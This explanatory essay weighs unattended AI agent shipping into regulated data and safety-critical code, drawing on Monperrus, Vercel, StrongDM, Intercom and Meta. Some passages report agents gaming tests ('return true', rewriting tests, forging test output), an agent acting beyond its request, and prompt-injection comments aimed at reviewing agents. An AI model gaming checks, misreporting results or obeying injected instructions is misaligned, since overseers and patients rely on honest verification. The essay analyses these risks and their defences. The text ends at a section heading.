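# Whether AI agents should ship unattended into regulated data or safety-critical code

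## What unattended shipping is, and why regulated and safety-critical systems differ

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, run tests and carry out multi-step tasks. Some companies now ship some of their agents' changes unattended, meaning that no person approves the specific change before it goes live. Unattended shipping is most disputed for software that handles regulated data (data subject to law or binding industry rules, such as health records, payment card data and financial records) and for safety-critical code, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious physical damage.

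The practice is recent. *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how a couple of years earlier AI help with programming mostly meant autocomplete, where a tool proposed the rest of a line and the programmer accepted or rejected it. Anthropic released its agent Claude Code in February 2025. In May 2025 GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, added an agent that accepts an assignment and returns a finished set of changes, and OpenAI launched Codex, which works on several tasks in parallel, each in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems. Programmers using autocomplete saw every line as it was added, but an agent's work may be seen only once it is finished, or not at all.

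In this debate, human approval means that an identified person, who could have refused, decided that one particular change may go live. A manager who signs a policy letting all documentation changes merge automatically has approved the policy, but each change merged under it ships unattended. A developer who clicks "approve" without examining a change closely enough to find a fault has rubber-stamped it. The change is recorded as approved, though it has had hardly more scrutiny than an unattended one.

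### From request to live use

Most teams keep their software in a shared repository and change it through a fixed series of steps. The pull request is the central step. It is a proposed set of code changes that waits for checks and approval before it joins the main code. Every step can run without a person.

| Step | What happens | How the person drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Someone describes a fault or a wanted feature | An error alert, a timer or another agent opens the task |
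| Code | The agent explores the files and edits them | The developer switches off the prompts that ask permission for each action |
| Tests | Programs run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones | The agent writes the tests as well as the code |
| Pull request | The agent packages the change with a description | The agent opens the request under its own account |
| Approval | A reviewer accepts or refuses the change | Another agent approves, or the repository demands no approval |
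| Merge | The change joins the main code | The platform merges as soon as the checks pass |
| Deployment | The new version goes into live use | A pipeline deploys every merge |
| Monitoring | The team watches for errors and complaints | Software watches a set of thresholds |
| Revert | The team restores the earlier version | Software restores it when a threshold trips |

The coding step is the easiest one to run without a person. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task description. The model's response may contain tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness can prompt the user for permission before it executes sensitive calls. It then adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model's response indicates that the task is finished.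 Developers who trust the agent, or who have confined it to a sandbox and have plenty of tests, can set the harness to accept every call. They lose little by doing so, as long as somebody reviews the finished change.

Whether or not shipping is attended, software builds and tests changes before a project accepts them. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) describes this as continuous integration. *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists typical steps: searching for leftover to-do notes, making the code's layout consistent, and testing whether the new code still works with the rest of the application and with outside services. These checks cover only what somebody thought of beforehand, so a test suite that never tries to open a patient's file from the wrong account won't detect code that allows it.

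At approval, a person can still refuse a change before it affects anyone outside the firm. Many teams had automated every step after approval long before agents arrived. Their pipelines deploy each merged change, often to a small share of users at first, and monitoring software restores the old version if errors rise. But these teams assumed that a colleague had read the change. If nobody has, the only remaining checks are the tests before release and the error counts after it.

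The last three steps take longer for physical products. A web team can deploy and revert a change within minutes, but a device maker may have to install new firmware on thousands of machines, some of which only a technician can update.

### Writing, approving, acting, and running inside the product

People who argue about "AI in production" often have different arrangements in mind, and the risks differ with the job that the model does.

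An agent can write code without deciding whether it ships. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, Google reports that AI generates three quarters of its new code and that human developers then review it. This would not be unattended shipping even if AI generated all of the code, because a person still decides on each change.

An agent may also approve changes by reading the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and returning a verdict that the platform treats like a human reviewer's. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that an agent already does this for more than half of the pull requests in one large repository. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes building this into the platforms by giving a reviewing agent a cryptographically signed identity, an entry in the audit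 log and the same power as a human reviewer to approve a change, ask for alterations or block it.

Separation of duties is the long-standing rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve or release it. Approval by an agent strains this rule, which can be strained even when a human approves the agent's work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study in which Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology classified 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, all in fairly popular public repositories. In 78.9% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, fixed it where necessary and merged it. Often that developer had also given the agent its task. The record shows two accounts, the agent's and the developer's, so the rule looks satisfied, but only one person saw the change.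 This is ordinary practice for an open-source library, but a bank's auditor would expect a second person to have reviewed the change.

An agent with access to live systems can skip the pipeline. Suppose a hospital's support team asks one to remove a duplicate patient entry, and the agent runs a command against the live database. Nobody approves a pull request or runs tests first, and the hospital can undo the change only if somebody kept a backup. Agents also take steps that their users did not foresee. Gradient Institute recounts how the software engineer Simon Willison asked a model to inspect a small visual bug, and it wrote its own automation code and opened browsers on his machine. With production credentials, this would have been an unapproved change to a live system, and a rule that governs only pull requests would not have covered it.

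Finally, a model can run inside the finished product, for example to summarise a patient's notes within the records system. People may have approved the surrounding software at every stage, but nobody has approved the particular summary that a doctor reads. How to test and supervise the model in use is a separate question from who approves code, since a team can ship hand-written software with a model inside it, or agent-written software with none.

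### How much code agents write in 2026

Agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's coverage of GitHub's annual report. In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by the toolmaker JetBrains, agents had generated an average of about 47% of the code respondents produced at work in the previous month (summarised in ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*, 2026).

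Both figures probably overstate AI use in regulated and safety-critical industries. Developers who work mainly in C and C++, the languages of much embedded software, told JetBrains that they wrote 38% of their code without any AI help, compared with 27% for all respondents. In a sample of public repositories that GitHub sorted by industry, agents created less than 3% of pull requests in health care, according to ITmedia's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Hospitals and device makers keep most of their code private, though, so the public sample is a weak guide to them. Individual developers also handle regulated data. Alberto Chierici, who wrote the Gradient Institute explainer, describes an app he built for his wife that holds sensitive health data, uses encryption and has obligations under the GDPR, the European data-protection law. He used Claude Code to finish and roll out a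 complex new feature in about an hour and a half.

How much of this code goes live unread is harder to say. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracks GitHub repositories that contain agent pull requests. In May 2025, 34% of these repositories merged every such request without review; by February 2026, 13% did. Projects that skip review do so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers open-source AI research code, finds that people reviewed pull requests less often when they showed traces of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Agents' code thus gets less human attention than people's, though by the first paper's count the gap is narrowing. Any such count misses some cases because, as Robbes and colleagues point out, developers can switch off the marks that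 agents leave in the record.

### Where the decision departs from routine delegation

A manager who delegates a routine task accepts some mistakes. The firm that saves the time also bears the consequences of the errors, can usually correct them, and knows after a few months roughly how often they occur. Under those conditions, unattended shipping is an ordinary business decision. Regulated data and safety-critical code break those conditions in several ways at once.

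A faulty release usually harms people outside the firm that shipped it. Faster releases save the firm money, but a patient whose record leaks never knew about its release policy and had no chance to refuse it. Patients also benefit when fixes arrive sooner, so their interests partly overlap with the firm's. But the firm decides how much risk to take, and it bears only the part of the harm that leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

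Reverting a change restores the code but doesn't undo harm the change has already caused, such as disclosing a diagnosis or injuring a patient. Much of the case for light review on the web is that a team that can undo a mistake in five minutes need not work hard to prevent it. When the harm can't be reversed, that work has to happen before release. Delay can also cause permanent harm, because an attacker can exploit a known security hole while the fix waits three days for a reviewer.

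The team behind an ordinary website tests a new version partly by releasing it to a few users and seeing what breaks. A medical device maker must produce its evidence before release, including a statement of what the software must do, the hazards the team considered and the tests that cover them. Gradient Institute observes that procurement, assurance and accountability were "built for a slower world", and that delivery is now limited by an organisation's ability to check software and take responsibility for it. Agents can draft the paperwork as fast as the code, but it is less clear how far a test report can be trusted when the system that wrote it also made the change.

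The law also assigns duties to particular parties: the organisation that holds the records, the manufacturer that sells the device and, in some industries, an individual who signs. They can delegate the work to an agent, but they remain answerable for it whether or not anyone read the change. Even Monperrus, who wants to end routine human review, reserves human approval for "regulated code paths where a named human must bear legal accountability".

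The remaining difficulty is that showing serious failures are very rare takes a very long clean record. Suppose that each unattended change has the same small probability *p* of causing a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* changes in a row cause none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with *n* clean changes at the usual 95% confidence level. Vercel reports a clean run of 671 changes, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to nearly 0.5% (the company's own, slightly more cautious formula gives 0.6%). That is reassuring for a website, but to support a claim of fewer than one serious failure in 100,000 changes, a firm would need about 300,000 clean ones. At 400 changes a week, roughly the rate in Vercel's repository, that would take more than fourteen years. The underlying models change every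 few months, so the early part of the record would describe systems no longer in use.

The same arithmetic applies to changes that people approve, and no hospital supplier can prove such a rate for its human reviewers either. This is one reason safety rules are based on how a team built and checked its software rather than on a count of past failures. Such a count also misses failures that nobody noticed.

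### One faulty line in three systems

An agent tidying code might change `and` to `or` in a check that is meant to allow an action only when two conditions both hold. The check would still allow cases that meet both conditions and block those that meet neither, but it would now also allow cases that meet only one, which are rare in normal use.

In a marketing site, the check might show unpublished pages to visitors who are logged in `and` are editors. After the edit, any logged-in customer can open a draft. The company bears most of the embarrassment, can close the gap in minutes by reverting the edit, and didn't owe anyone a test report beforehand. A firm may therefore reasonably take this risk in most cases, though not if the draft is, for example, a listed company's quarterly results. The label "marketing site" can also mislead, since Vercel's repository for its marketing pages also contains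 its sign-up flow and customer dashboards.

In a hospital records system, the two conditions might be that the user is a clinician `and` belongs to the team treating the patient. If that `and` becomes `or`, every clinician can read every record, including those of colleagues, neighbours and former spouses. The system keeps running without errors. Fewer requests are refused, which looks like an improvement on a monitoring screen, and the access log records each improper reading as authorised. The hospital may find out months later, from an audit or a patient's complaint, and must then work out whose records people opened without cause. Restoring the old line takes a minute, but it can't undo the disclosures.

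An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Suppose the software accepts a rate only if it is within the limit for the drug, say 20 millilitres an hour, `and` within what the pump can physically deliver, say 999. If a nurse means to enter 10.0 but types 100, this check rejects the entry. If the `and` is changed to `or`, the check accepts the entry because 100 is below 999, and the patient receives ten times the intended dose. The pump works normally until someone makes this mistake. If nurses make it once in 10,000 entries, a trial of the first 1,000 infusions has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. Once the manufacturer learns of the fault, it has to correct every pump in every hospital that bought one.

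A human reader may or may not have caught the word. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, reports that the median pull request was 72 lines in June 2026, up from 44 a year earlier. A two-letter word in the middle of a tidy-up is easy to miss. A test that enters a rate between the two limits would fail every time, but someone must have written that test, and an agent that treats its edit as correct may change the test to match.

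### Four positions

Monperrus argues that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost than people, so human approval should remain mandatory only for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. Vercel takes a narrower approach, in which a model sorts changes by risk, agents release the low-risk ones, and people still approve changes that touch authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. A stricter view requires an identified person to approve every change to safety-critical code or to systems that hold regulated data, however harmless the change appears. The most restrictive view would bar generative models from writing such code at all, on the ground that nobody knows how to predict their errors and neither reviewers nor tests can make up for that.

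## The case for ending human code review

In June 2026, Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued that agents should displace mandatory human review altogether, though he allows some exceptions. To his knowledge, nobody had made this argument before. He starts from four purposes of review described in studies of developers at Microsoft and Google: finding defects, keeping to a common style, passing knowledge between colleagues, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. If agents can serve all four at least as well as people, and more cheaply, he argues, a team has no reason to make a person read every change.

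His case is strongest on defects. A human reviewer reads a diff, whereas an agent can work with the whole file, the test suite, the history of each function and the documentation at once. It can also write a fix and run the tests without waiting for a colleague to be free. In the hospital records system where an agent changed `and` to `or`, a colleague might only skim the diff at the end of the day. A second agent could trace every screen that relies on the check, write the missing test (a clinician from another ward asks for the record) and block the merge when the test fails.

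Style is easier still, since formatting programs have enforced much of it for years. To spread knowledge, Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and update the documentation at every merge. He gives no separate argument that agents can serve the fourth purpose, keeping a team aware of its own code. He concedes that there may be less informal conversation, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, warns that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it. A hospital supplier would notice that loss when the records system fails at night and nobody on call knows how the access check works.

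### Human review as an unstable halfway stage

Most organisations that use coding agents have the agent write the code and a person review it. Monperrus calls this a dead end for two reasons.

One argument for ending human code review is that it gives little assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code with a subtle error that shows up only when somebody runs the full test suite or traces the data through the whole program. Checking the code thoroughly would take hours, so the reviewer sees that it looks right and the tests pass, and approves it. The firm then has a record of approval based on little scrutiny, which is arguably worse than no record because auditors and customers rely on it.

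The other argument is volume. Monperrus cites a finding that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, which is four to six hours of a 40-hour week. If each change takes as long to review as before, tripling the number of changes would raise that to 12 to 18 hours, and five times as many would raise it to 20 to 30. A firm that won't spend those hours must let the queue grow or read each change faster, which weakens the assurance further. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review the first agent's work, and that a person step in only when the reviewing agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

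The argument from volume depends on the firm wanting every change its agents can write. A pump maker that releases new firmware twice a year gains little from hundreds of changes a week, and can limit its agents' output to what its reviewers have time to read. This gives up some speed, but speed is worth less to a firm that must spend months assembling evidence before each release. Review is also not declining everywhere. In the GitHub repositories tracked in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share that merged every agent pull request unreviewed fell between May 2025 and February 2026, although the data don't show whether reviewers read the code carefully or just clicked to approve it.

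### When a review costs more than it saves

From these points Monperrus concludes that the balance of cost and benefit has already turned for routine changes. He offers no calculation, but the reasoning is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a serious fault that the agents missed, *q* the chance that a human reviewer would catch it, *H* the cost of the harm and *c* the cost of the review, including delay. Review pays for itself when

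*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

Monperrus holds that *c* stays roughly constant while *p* falls as agents improve, so at some point the left side drops below the right.

Suppose a review costs $50, one change in 10,000 contains a serious fault that the agents missed, and a person would catch half of these. Review then breaks even if a serious fault causes $1 million in harm. A shop whose worst likely failure is an afternoon of lost sales should stop reviewing. A hospital supplier whose worst failure exposes a million patients' records probably should not, even if its agents and reviewers are no better or worse than the shop's. The calculation also depends on knowing the fault rate, and a firm would need about 30,000 changes with no missed serious faults to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. The shift in the balance that Monperrus describes may therefore have happened for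 most software but not yet for regulated systems.

### His answers to objections, and his exception

Monperrus answers five objections, some more convincingly than others. He responds well to the objection that only people can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. He argues that reviewers of single changes mostly comment on surface faults and style, so that judgement is better made in design documents and separate architecture reviews.

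Monperrus also accepts that a model may silently approve a change it has misunderstood, where an unsure person would usually speak up. He proposes requiring agreement among several agents, possibly built on different models, and training reviewing agents to abstain when they don't know. Agreement is a weaker safeguard if the agents tend to miss the same faults. He acknowledges this risk for security flaws when one family of models both writes and reviews the code, and proposes specialised security models for that work.

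Monperrus has no solution to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Someone who can submit a pull request could add a comment telling the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. He writes that no defence fully solves this and that human reviewers aren't a target for this kind of attack. This is a serious gap for a system that holds medical or payment records, because criminals have a reason to attack it and the reviewing agent could approve code that lets them in.

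The last objection concerns ethics and accountability. An agent may not notice that a change to usage tracking violates people's reasonable expectations of privacy, and legal frameworks assume that a named person made the decision. Monperrus replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in the requirements, before anyone writes code, and in monitoring after release. Scrutinizing the requirements is sensible, but monitoring helps less with regulated data because it detects a disclosure only after it has happened.

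He largely concedes the legal part of the objection, keeping human approval for regulated code that a named person must answer for. His conclusion also keeps it for security-critical parts of regulated systems and for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If people can't find subtle errors in agents' code, they can't find them in regulated code either, and the named person would be responsible for something she couldn't properly check. Monperrus could reply that the exception makes better review possible, because a team that reads 20 changes a week instead of 400 can spend twenty times as long on each. But that would justify concentrating human review on regulated code, not shipping such code unattended.

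### How well the evidence supports him

Monperrus states that he presents no new empirical study. His main evidence of agents' ability is SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real bug report from a popular Python project and counts the bug as fixed if the agent's patch passes the project's tests. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the tasks in early trials, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025.

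In February 2026, four months before his paper, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the curated subset behind many of these scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests understate agents' ability, and earlier exposure to the problems overstates it. Neither defect shows that agents are poor programmers, and models have improved since.

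A bigger weakness is that SWE-bench measures repair, whereas Monperrus needs evidence about review. An agent passes by satisfying existing tests, but a reviewer is most useful for catching faults that no test covers. His evidence about review comes mainly from work published in 2022 and 2023, before today's agents existed. To support his claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, he cites a Microsoft paper from 2015, when humans wrote all the code under review. Both claims may well be true, but Monperrus gives firms no error rate to put into the inequality above.

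### StrongDM's Software Factory

StrongDM has gone further in practice than Monperrus proposes. The company sells access management, which controls who can reach a customer's databases, servers and cloud services. In July 2025 its co-founder and technology chief, Justin McCarthy, formed a team with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, to see how far they could get without writing code by hand. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that the team adopted two rules, that humans must not write code and that they must not review it. People specify what the software should do, and agents write it, run it and correct it until it meets the specification. McCarthy traces the idea to an October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Claude 3.5. He says that earlier models accumulated mistakes over a long task until the program failed, while long runs with the new one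 tended to make the code more correct.

The team made no progress until it added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. A function containing only `return true` passes any test that checks only for a true result. In an access check, that function would let everybody in. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because an agent that can edit the whole codebase can rewrite a test to match the code.

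The team's answer was to write scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often to keep them outside the codebase. In one scenario, a new employee might ask for access to a finance spreadsheet, receive it, change departments and lose it again. The agents that write the code don't see the scenarios, so they can't tailor the code to them. McCarthy compares scenarios to a holdout set in machine learning, the examples kept out of training to check whether a model has learned anything general.

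Much of StrongDM's software contains models and may behave differently from run to run. The team therefore replaced pass and fail with a score it calls satisfaction, which is the fraction of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. A language model can make that judgement. If 970 of 1,000 runs look satisfactory, the score is 97%.

StrongDM's team had agents build working replicas of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack and three Google office products, because running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and trigger their abuse detection. *Digital Twin Universe* describes how the team builds each replica from the service's published interface and observed quirks, then compares it with the live service until it finds no more differences. The team can also use the replicas for tests that would be dangerous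 on a live system, such as making a login service fail halfway through removing a dismissed employee's access.

Simon Willison saw StrongDM's system in October 2025, when the team was three months old. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), he reports that the software managed user permissions across connected services. His screenshot of the team's Slack replica shows simulated new employees introducing themselves, shortly before they need access to other simulated systems. He found it notable that anyone would build security software from code that a model wrote and no human reviewed. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares source code to the weights of a trained model, which are numbers that nobody reads. The team judges whether the code is correct only by how it behaves.

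This is a more serious substitute for review than an ordinary test suite, and hiding the scenarios deals directly with the `return true` problem. For regulated data, though, the satisfaction score can miss harm to people other than the user. In the hospital example, the doctor who opens a neighbour's record is satisfied because she gets what she asked for, but this harms the patient, who takes no part in the scenario. The score would register the fault only if somebody had written scenarios in which the software should refuse, and even then an average can hide it. If one run in 1,000 tests that refusal, the software can fail it every time and still score 99.9%.

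The hidden scenarios may also lose some of their independence. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the loop runs until the code passes them and keeps passing. Repeated revision against the same scenarios selects code that suits them, so the final score probably overstates how well the software will handle new cases. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* adds that the models that write and judge the code may share blind spots, and that it's unclear who would be liable for a fault no human saw.

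The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement, which Willison converts to $20,000 a month. If an engineer also costs $20,000 a month and spends 15% of her time on review, that review costs $3,000 a month. The model spending covers writing code as well as checking it, and may produce far more software. Still, it casts doubt on Monperrus's assumption that checking by agents is cheap.

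McCarthy's essay reports no defect rate, no security record and no comparison with reviewed code. StrongDM's *Products* lists three things the factory produced: a store for agents' working context, a coding agent, and StrongDM ID, an identity service for people and agents. None of this shows how much of the access software customers already relied on came from the factory. StrongDM showed that three people could build working security software this way, but not how often that software fails.

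### What has happened to the project

Delinea (2026), another access-management company, announced on 15 January 2026 that it would buy StrongDM, before McCarthy published his essay on 6 February. It completed the purchase on 5 March, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). Delinea's later customer page, *StrongDM*, covers access control but does not mention the Software Factory, so it is unclear whether Delinea still builds software this way. McCarthy has left to run a company called Diffusion. His undated conference biography on Sched describes its business as software factories for "high-consequence settings", which suggests that he still believes in the method.

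Chauhan now takes a less absolute position. In navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (May 2026), he still thinks that reading every line is a poor use of people, but he would let obvious changes through without a human while "the scary stuff hits a checkpoint and waits for a human". He wants each pull request to include proof: a run that fails before the change, a run that passes after it, and a note of what remains uncertain. He also wants the check kept out of the agent's control, because agents will claim success and even forge test output. The failures he lists include replicas that drift away from the real services, agents that learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user, and a review queue full of changes that nobody really read, which is also Monperrus's complaint about human approval.

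Delinea, StrongDM's new owner, has begun to sell a system for human approval in software factories. It announced the system jointly with Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, on 19 March 2026 (Yubico, 2026). When an agent reaches a high-consequence step, such as releasing code to production or handling sensitive data, it must wait until a person signs the action with a physical key. The system identifies agents with StrongDM ID, one of the products of StrongDM's own factory. The signature proves that a particular person was present and authorised the release, but that person can sign without reading any of the code.

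## The case for letting agents ship only low-risk changes

Monperrus would have agents approve most code, with an exception for regulated code. Vercel and several other companies instead decide change by change, letting an agent approve those that software rates as low-risk and requiring a person to approve the rest. A firm that can tell its harmless changes from its dangerous ones can decide whether human review is worthwhile for each kind of change, for example by dropping it for button colours and keeping it for the login code.

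Reserving human review for higher-risk changes is a fairly conventional principle. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises on its security blog that automated checks alone might suffice for many low-risk paths, while higher-risk changes warrant a human checkpoint. Using a language model to sort changes by risk is newer.

Vercel adopted this approach after studying its own pull requests. They waited an average of 29 hours to merge once ready, yet people had approved over half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. The company distinguishes alignment (agreeing what to build and how) from verification (confirming that it works). It argues that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification, which it says AI does well. A silent approval may still be careful, since a reviewer has nothing to add to a correct three-line fix, but a firm can reasonably question whether review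 justifies a 29-hour delay.

### How Vercel sorts its changes

In the system that Vercel described in April 2026, a Google Gemini model reads each pull request's diff, title and description and labels its risk HIGH or LOW. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers visual changes, tests, documentation, refactors (which reorganise code without meaning to change what it does) and features that are still switched off. The model has to quote lines from the diff and give its reasons before it chooses a label, so that the label rests on evidence. If it finds no evidence of risk in those lines, it defaults to LOW. Vercel otherwise tuned it to err towards HIGH, because a false HIGH leads to one unnecessary review, while a false LOW releases risky code without review. Each assessment costs about five cents.

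Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files is always rated HIGH. A person must also approve any change to the paths listed in CODEOWNERS, a file that assigns parts of a repository to people or teams. Engineers can still request a human review of anything they submit.

Prompt injection is also a danger here because the classifier reads text that an attacker may have written. Vercel gives the model no tools, strips out invisible characters that can carry hidden instructions, and never lets it approve changes from first-time contributors. If the model fails or returns nonsense, the change goes to a person. The company says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk change approved automatically. That seems to understate the risk, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labeled LOW, and then only the tests and the fixed rules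 could stop it.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labelled every change but the labels had no effect, while the team spent about three weeks revising the prompt. In the second, the agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could click a link to dispute it. The team added confirmed mistakes to its test set. A LOW label counted as approval only in the last phase.

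The company also decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if live deployments were rolled back more than 7.2 times a week, or if the engineers' mood soured. These limits suit a website, but they are loose for a hospital. The revert rate for low-risk changes that people had reviewed was 0.39%, so unreviewed ones could have been reverted thirteen times as often without ending the experiment, though Vercel also cites a stricter safety threshold of 1% when it reports the result. The larger problem for a hospital is that reverts and rollbacks count only the faults that somebody notices, so the altered access check in the hospital example would not raise either number.

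### What the trial found

An agent reviews and merges 58% of the repository's pull requests without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. That record doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly half a percent, but it suggests that human review was adding little for changes of this kind.

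Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, which weakens the comparison. They probably asked for review when they were unsure, so the reviewed group would contain more of the harder changes. Some may just like having their work reviewed, since 70% of these voluntary reviews produced no comments.

One rollback during the trial was tied to an incident. An engineer had changed how the site redirects visitors, and a human reviewer approved the change even though the classifier had labelled it HIGH. Vercel attributes the failure to the reviewer rather than the classifier. A regulated firm might still find this worrying, since the method relies on human review for the most dangerous changes.

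Vercel would reply that people review better when they review less. Its reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got a first look after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. But they rubber-stamped high-risk changes almost as often as before, at 11.9% compared with 12.4%. The agent had also started warning reviewers why a change was risky, which may explain the extra security comments just as well as the lighter load does.

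### Intercom, Customer.io and Meta

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a similar practice at the company, which sells customer-service software. Agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, and a reviewing agent approves over 19% of all pull requests with no human reviewer. That agent splits the review among sub-agents. One judges whether the description states the problem properly, another checks whether the code does what the description promises, and others look for safety concerns, faulty logic and known bad patterns. The reviewing agent refuses large changes and tells the author to break them up. New code goes live an average of 12 minutes after merging, and Intercom expects the engineer who shipped it to watch it and be ready to roll it back.

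Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-authored backend changes, against 5.39% of human-authored ones. It offers the gap as evidence for its approval pipeline, but the figures group changes by who wrote them, so they are weak evidence about who should approve them. People must have approved much of the AI-authored code, since agents drive 93% of pull requests and the reviewing agent approves only about a fifth on its own. The work also wasn't assigned at random, and the few changes people still write by hand may be unusually difficult or emergency repairs. The direct evidence on agent approval is thinner. A pilot of just over 100 agent-approved changes had no reverts, but Intercom gives no separate revert rate for the 497 changes that AI both wrote and approved in the first four weeks of wider use.

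Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, describes a more explicit scheme at Customer.io, which sends marketing messages for other businesses. Its software first rates a change's complexity by the number of lines, files and components involved, and raises that rating if the change touches a sensitive area such as permissions or encryption. It then considers tests, rollback plans and other grounds for confidence. These come last because good tests can make a complex change safer without making it simpler. AI approves over 60% of the company's pull requests, and Bates reports no production incidents after 500 such approvals.

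Meta has by far the longest record. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Changes from Meta's code-editing agent pass through several filters:

- The agent works from a standard set of instructions for each kind of task, such as removing dead code. Over the previous 60 days, changes made under those instructions must have caused no production incidents and few reverts.
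- A statistical model, trained to predict which changes cause trouble, must place the change among the least risky: the lowest half for task types with a strong record, the lowest fifth for others.
- A language model must then sort every part of the change into a list of safe categories, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten.
- An approved change waits for a set period before it merges, and a person can still reject it during that time.

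RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at a third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random, and a system that selects the safest changes should have fewer incidents even if its review adds nothing. More telling evidence comes from a terse footnote about experts who examined the incidents. Its most natural reading is that they judged a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

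### Regulated firms

RADAR does not cover code within the scope of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on the accuracy of companies' financial reports. Meta can therefore merge hundreds of thousands of changes unread without testing the practice on that part of its regulated code. Vercel and Intercom say their arrangements satisfy the compliance frameworks they work under, but neither reports separate results for regulated code.

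BNY (the Bank of New York), a large bank with about 8,000 developers, has planned to sort its changes this way. Jason Valentino, who heads its software engineering strategy, explains the plan in DX's *Mapping the new SDLC at BNY*. The bank would assess each incoming change against fixed criteria. AI would handle small, incremental changes under rules set by the bank and by individual teams, and a change of 10,000 lines would go to a person. This was still a goal when he spoke, and AI review was optional and ran on developers' own machines. BNY does already use ordinary rules, without AI, to approve some release requests automatically. The security scan must be clean, the release must fall within its permitted window, and the team must not have caused a major incident lately. The bank is also rewriting its policies because, Valentino says, "you have to scratch that word human" from the passages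 on review.

Size is a convenient criterion for a bank because anyone can check it and an auditor can reproduce it. But it measures how hard a change is to read, which has little to do with how much harm the change can do. Changing `and` to `or` in an access check is a tiny edit that can let in unauthorized users.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, is moving from AI assistants to "bounded" agents in its own software development, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Wal.sh's *AGNTCon + MCPCon North America 2026* lists a talk on this by FINRA engineer Geetha Ramachandran for 23 October 2026. Neither the foundation's article nor the programme states what the bounds are or whether the agents may approve anything. FINRA's executives have been clearer about the firms they oversee. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents acting without human validation and approval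 as a risk, and notes that brokers have begun to explore software development agents under varying degrees of oversight. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, wants firms to have people who are accountable for the processes given to AI and who look at the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. A broker could meet that standard by requiring human approval only for risky changes, but neither executive endorses this approach.

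### How many risky changes slip through

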